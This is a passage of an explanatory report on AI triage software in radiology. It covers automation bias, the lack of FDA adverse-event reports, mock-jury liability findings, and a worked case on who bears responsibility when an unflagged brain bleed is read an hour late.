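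A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found an even larger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product and made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

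False alarms can also mislead radiologists. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues had nine radiologists read 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). Half of the scans had at least one false mark, and these marks made the radiologists more suspicious of an aneurysm.

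All three experiments tested diagnostic aids. American triage products can't mark a location, so they give the radiologist much less to follow. The mammography experiments also contained far more errors than radiologists meet in practice. The results could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to triage. Frequent errors might make readers more careful, whereas a radiologist who has learned that unflagged scans are rarely positive may search them less carefully.

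### Evidence from triage flags

Studies of triage flags in hospitals have not found effects this large, but they are not well suited to detecting them. In the Alabama study of head CTs by Savage and colleagues, which found no time saving, the flags did not improve radiologists' accuracy either, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*. Radiologists alone were more accurate than the software alone. The lack of improvement is evidence against the idea that a flag also works as a second reader. It doesn't show how radiologists handle the few bleeds the software fails to flag, because those cases have little effect on average accuracy.

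Better evidence on those bleeds comes from *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025), a prospective study at several hospitals. The software missed 45 bleeds, and the radiologists found all of them. The radiologists missed 12 others, all of which the software had detected. The paper recommends such software as a second opinion, so the study is closer to a test of a diagnostic aid than of a triage flag. Finding all 45 is encouraging, but with so few cases, the radiologists' true miss rate for bleeds the software misses could be as high as 8%, compared with the roughly 1% of all bleeds that they missed.

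Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' pulmonary embolism study covers far more scans but has no independent check on the diagnosis. They call the product a diagnostic platform, but the only output they analyse is whether it flagged a clot. Radiologists agreed with 84% of flags and 97% of negative results. In the other 3% of negative results, they diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, so they were still looking for clots on unflagged scans. The study can't show how many clots both the radiologists and the software missed.

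Follow-up scans clarify these disagreements a little. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that after a radiologist diagnosed a clot the software had not flagged, both the radiologist and the software found no clot in 54% of scans made within the next 30 days. Treatment may have dissolved the clot by then, or the first diagnosis may have been wrong. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them, so a flag's influence depended a good deal on which radiologist read the scan.

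Radiologists say they defer little to the software. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with an FDA-cleared tool for brain haemorrhage. Half trusted the tool when it agreed with their interpretation, but only two did when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 12 thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 22 agreed that the extra time spent on them outweighed the benefits.

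These answers are hard to reconcile with the embolism study, in which radiologists rejected only 12% of flags by the second year. The two groups used different products for different conditions, and the radiologists in the embolism study may have accepted flags because they agreed with them. But if Kottler is right that the software changes a reader's suspicion without the reader noticing, a survey can't measure the change. Even so, a minority of the teleradiologists admitted to looking less carefully after a negative result.

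### Where the sick patients are on the list

Reordering could affect how radiologists read images even if they never saw a flag. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The chest X-ray review mentioned above suggests, but doesn't test, that a radiologist who spends most of the day on normal images may similarly become more likely to miss an abnormal one.

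Triage software concentrates the positive scans at the top of the list. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans of the lung arteries, 61% of the flagged scans show a clot, compared with about one in 56 of the unflagged ones. The radiologist reads many positive scans in quick succession, then dozens of normal ones. The clots in the unflagged scans also tend to be small, because the software misses small clots most often. If the prevalence effect applies to this list, radiologists would be most likely to miss the clots that the software also missed.

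An experiment could test this without any software. Researchers would give radiologists the same scans, either in random order or with most of the positive ones first, and count the clots they missed in the remaining scans. Existing studies of diagnostic aids can't answer the question because they changed what readers saw beside the image but didn't vary how often disease appeared.

### Errors that are hard to notice

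Radiologists would make up for many of these problems if they readily noticed the software's mistakes. Harrison.ai argued in a 2025 petition that licensed radiologists would readily detect changes in safety or effectiveness by looking at the images or through routine testing.

Carey reports that the FDA replied in its April 2026 refusal that a patient's true condition may not become clear until the software's output has already led to a misdiagnosis. It gave the example of screening mammography, where a physician often can't tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy. The agency also cited the limits of monitoring products after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

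The example fits head CT less well, because most bleeds are visible once a radiologist opens the scan. The radiologist can then recognise a single false flag or missed case, but will find it much harder to notice that the software has become worse. If an update lowered its sensitivity from 90% to 80%, a department would have to check whether the software had flagged each of about 85 bleeds to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 6.7% of emergency head CTs show a bleed, the department would need to keep a tally over about 1,300 scans. Few radiologists will do this from memory while working through a list.

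### Why no reports of harm prove little

Public databases contain no sign that triage software has harmed anyone. In 2026 the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* (TPLC) page for the main triage product code listed clearances but no adverse-event reports or recalls. Hardian Health, a regulatory consultancy, searched the FDA's records for 83 triage products under that code and 39 under the code for prioritisation software, and found no reports or recalls for any of them (*Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*).

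The same kind of page does show reports for other devices. The FDA's *TPLC* page for digital mammography systems lists 184 reports from 2021 to 2026, of which 109 concern machines that moved unintentionally. In 151 of the 184 reports, the patient had no symptoms or injury. Unlike a missed flag, an unexpected movement is obvious to everyone in the room, even if it hurts nobody.

Hardian Health finds only one credible explanation for the empty record, which is that nobody reports the products' failures. It rejects the other two it considers, that nobody uses the products and that they never fail. The accuracy studies support its conclusion. In the health system that Mansuri and colleagues studied, the software missed nearly 80 clots in the larger lung arteries. Most of these misses may have done no harm, and some may not have been reportable, because software with a stated sensitivity of 95%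 works as described when it misses one clot in 20. But a record with no reports for the whole class of products can't be a reasonable measure of how often they fail.

Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, while individual doctors may choose to report problems. The number of reports therefore depends heavily on who looks for errors. Software that simulates blood flow in the heart's arteries has 137 reports. Hardian Health writes that this is largely because the software's makers regularly review their own results and report possible missed disease. Their record looks worse than that of triage software makers, but they probably know more about their product's errors.

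The FDA warns against inferring safety from these counts. Its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* explains that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because users underreport events and nobody knows how often they use each device. The FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* adds that the number of reports alone can't establish whether a problem exists.

### How jurors judge a missed flag

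If a radiologist misses a bleed, a record that the software flagged it may now be used as evidence against them. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how much such evidence matters in a mock-jury experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), 652 members of the public read about a lawsuit over a missed brain bleed, and another 682 read about one over a missed lung cancer.

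The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of each story. In one, the radiologist worked without AI. In the other four, the AI either found the abnormality or also missed it, and the researchers either told participants how often such results were wrong or did not. Each participant then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

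| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI flag for the brain bleed, the share of jurors siding against the radiologist was almost 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was used (p = 0.01). When the AI had also missed the bleed, the difference from no AI could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The software could therefore hurt the radiologist's defence, but it did not clearly help unless the jurors also learned its error rate.

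The error rates in the experiment are realistic, but jurors could easily misunderstand them. The average product would have a false-positive share of about 50% among emergency head CTs, which gives jurors a fair reason to forgive a radiologist who dismissed a flag. The 1% figure is more misleading, because bleeds are so rare in emergency departments that even software that misses one in eight could reach it. Jurors who take the figure to mean that the software almost never misses a bleed may conclude that this one was nearly impossible to see.

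A real jury would also hear expert witnesses, discuss the case and decide whether the mistake caused the patient's injury, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. The comparison between versions is more trustworthy than any single figure, and it gives radiologists a reason to accept doubtful flags, or at least to order another test. Kim and colleagues also mention legal pressure to follow up on a mark. Such caution could explain some of the fall in rejected flags in the embolism study, though the study can't separate it from learning or trust.

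The same group tested a possible remedy in 2026 with 282 participants. In both versions, the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist concluded there was none. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein also suggested double reading to limit the software's influence on the radiologist's judgement.

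This remedy suits a diagnostic aid better than triage software, which is useful only if it flags the scan before the first reading. A hospital could hide the flag until the radiologist has reached a first conclusion, but the scan's jump to the top of the list would still reveal it. A second look also takes time. In the earlier queueing example, if radiologists spent an extra three minutes on each flagged scan, the average wait for the whole list would rise from 40 minutes to about 56.

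Malpractice cases offer little guidance so far. Most claims end in private settlements, and those that reach court can take years, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* calls the legal questions about AI largely unanswered and cites an estimate that an average radiologist faces at least one claim for every 100,000 scans, or every seven years. Disputes over flagged and unflagged scans are therefore likely.

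Patients have already sued over AI in another kind of device. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes two Texas lawsuits in which people who had strokes allege that AI in TruDi, a navigation system for surgeons, contributed to their injuries. Reuters could not verify the allegations. TruDi's current owner says the FDA reports show only that a surgeon was using the system when something went wrong. A patient harmed by a late reading would have an even harder time proving that triage software contributed, because the software never touched the patient or produced a wrong image.

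### A bleed opened an hour late

The claim that radiologists control when they read a scan is the hardest to defend. Suppose a 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department on a busy evening with a mild headache, a few days after a fall. The doctor orders a routine head CT, and the software misses a thin bleed at the edge of the brain. Six flagged scans go ahead of his, and at ten minutes each they delay his reading by an hour. That is far longer than the average delay in the queueing example, but a cluster of flags could easily produce it. The radiologist sees the blood immediately on opening the scan, but by then the bleed has grown and the man is drowsy.

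The radiologist read the scan correctly. Before opening it, they could have known that it was a routine head CT and perhaps how long it had been waiting, but not that it showed a bleed. Some radiologists wouldn't know that software had set the order. At Geisinger, radiologists were unaware that the software had upgraded routine scans, according to *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging*. Hiding the flags protects the reading from automation bias, but it also leaves radiologists unable to correct a bad order.

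The hospital could have known and changed much more. It chose to buy the software and let it reorder the list, and it decided how many radiologists were on duty that evening. It could have checked its records to see how many bleeds went unflagged and how long those patients waited, and since May 2026 it could have used the FDA's multi-QuCAD program to estimate the delay. It could also have set a maximum wait or given priority to fewer flags. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) compared 124 findings in people with lung cancer and in ordinary referrals, so that each hospital can choose which ones should move an X-ray up its list. A hospital that makes such detailed choices can hardly claim that the software alone decided the order.

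The manufacturer knew, or could have worked out from its test scans, how often its software misses thin bleeds. It could have published that figure and designed the product to warn staff when an unflagged scan has waited too long. It did not know how many scans were waiting that evening or how many radiologists were there to read them. In court it would probably argue that the product worked as described, since even software with the average sensitivity of 93.6% leaves about one bleed in 16 unflagged. It could also point to a label warning that an unflagged scan may still show a bleed. But that warning is meant for a radiologist looking at the scan and doesn't help while the scan is still waiting.

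The hospital also has a serious defence. Most patients with a bleed have their scans read sooner because of the software, and every method of ordering a list makes mistakes. Emergency departments have long let some patients go ahead of others on the judgement of a nurse who might be wrong. This is a good defence of installing the software, but a weaker one of installing it without a limit on waiting. In the Hamburg simulation, such a limit delayed patients with pneumothorax by only about three minutes on average.

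When a nurse or doctor underestimates how ill a patient is, the patient can ask whether that person acted reasonably, but here nobody judged that the man could wait another hour. The software found nothing, six other scans moved ahead of his, and no physician reviewed the software's result until it had taken effect. The radiologist is responsible for the reading, but it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the order of the worklist, which the hospital chose and the manufacturer understood better.

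The case may still centre on the radiologist, because the report carries the radiologist's name and the time of the late reading. To blame the hospital or the manufacturer, the patient's lawyers would need to know which scans were moved ahead of his and why. If the hospital doesn't record how the worklist order changes, the lawyers may be unable to show that the software caused any delay. They would also have to prove that treatment an hour earlier would have made a difference.

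### Overriding the list

Radiologists are usually free to open any scan at any time, as defenders of the software can point out. But this freedom is useful only if they know that software has changed the order, can see how long each scan has waited, and have some reason to suspect that an unflagged scan is urgent. The surest way to find out is to open the scan, which takes time away from other patients. Bansal told Diagnostic Imaging that he might have 40 urgent scans on his list at once, and that he finds it very helpful when software shows him which to read next. Checking the order by looking at each of the 40 for 15 seconds would take him ten minutes, and he could still miss a thin bleed.

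Overriding the list also carries a legal risk. A radiologist who passes over a flagged scan to open one that has waited longer will look careless if the flagged scan shows a bleed. Following the list is safer because, if the unflagged scan proves urgent, the radiologist can answer that the software did not flag it and that the hospital set the rule. The mock-jury experiments tested how people judge a wrong reading, not a wrong reading order, but their results suggest that radiologists face more legal risk from ignoring a flag than from trusting the lack of one.

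A hospital that relies on radiologists to override the software's order would therefore have to make overriding easy. The worklist would need to show when each scan arrived and how many others had overtaken it, and the department would have to tell radiologists that they may read a long-waiting scan before a flagged one. Even then, overrides would mostly help patients whose doctors are worried enough to phone the reading room. No doctor was that worried about the man with the mild headache, and his scan looked like any other routine request on the list.
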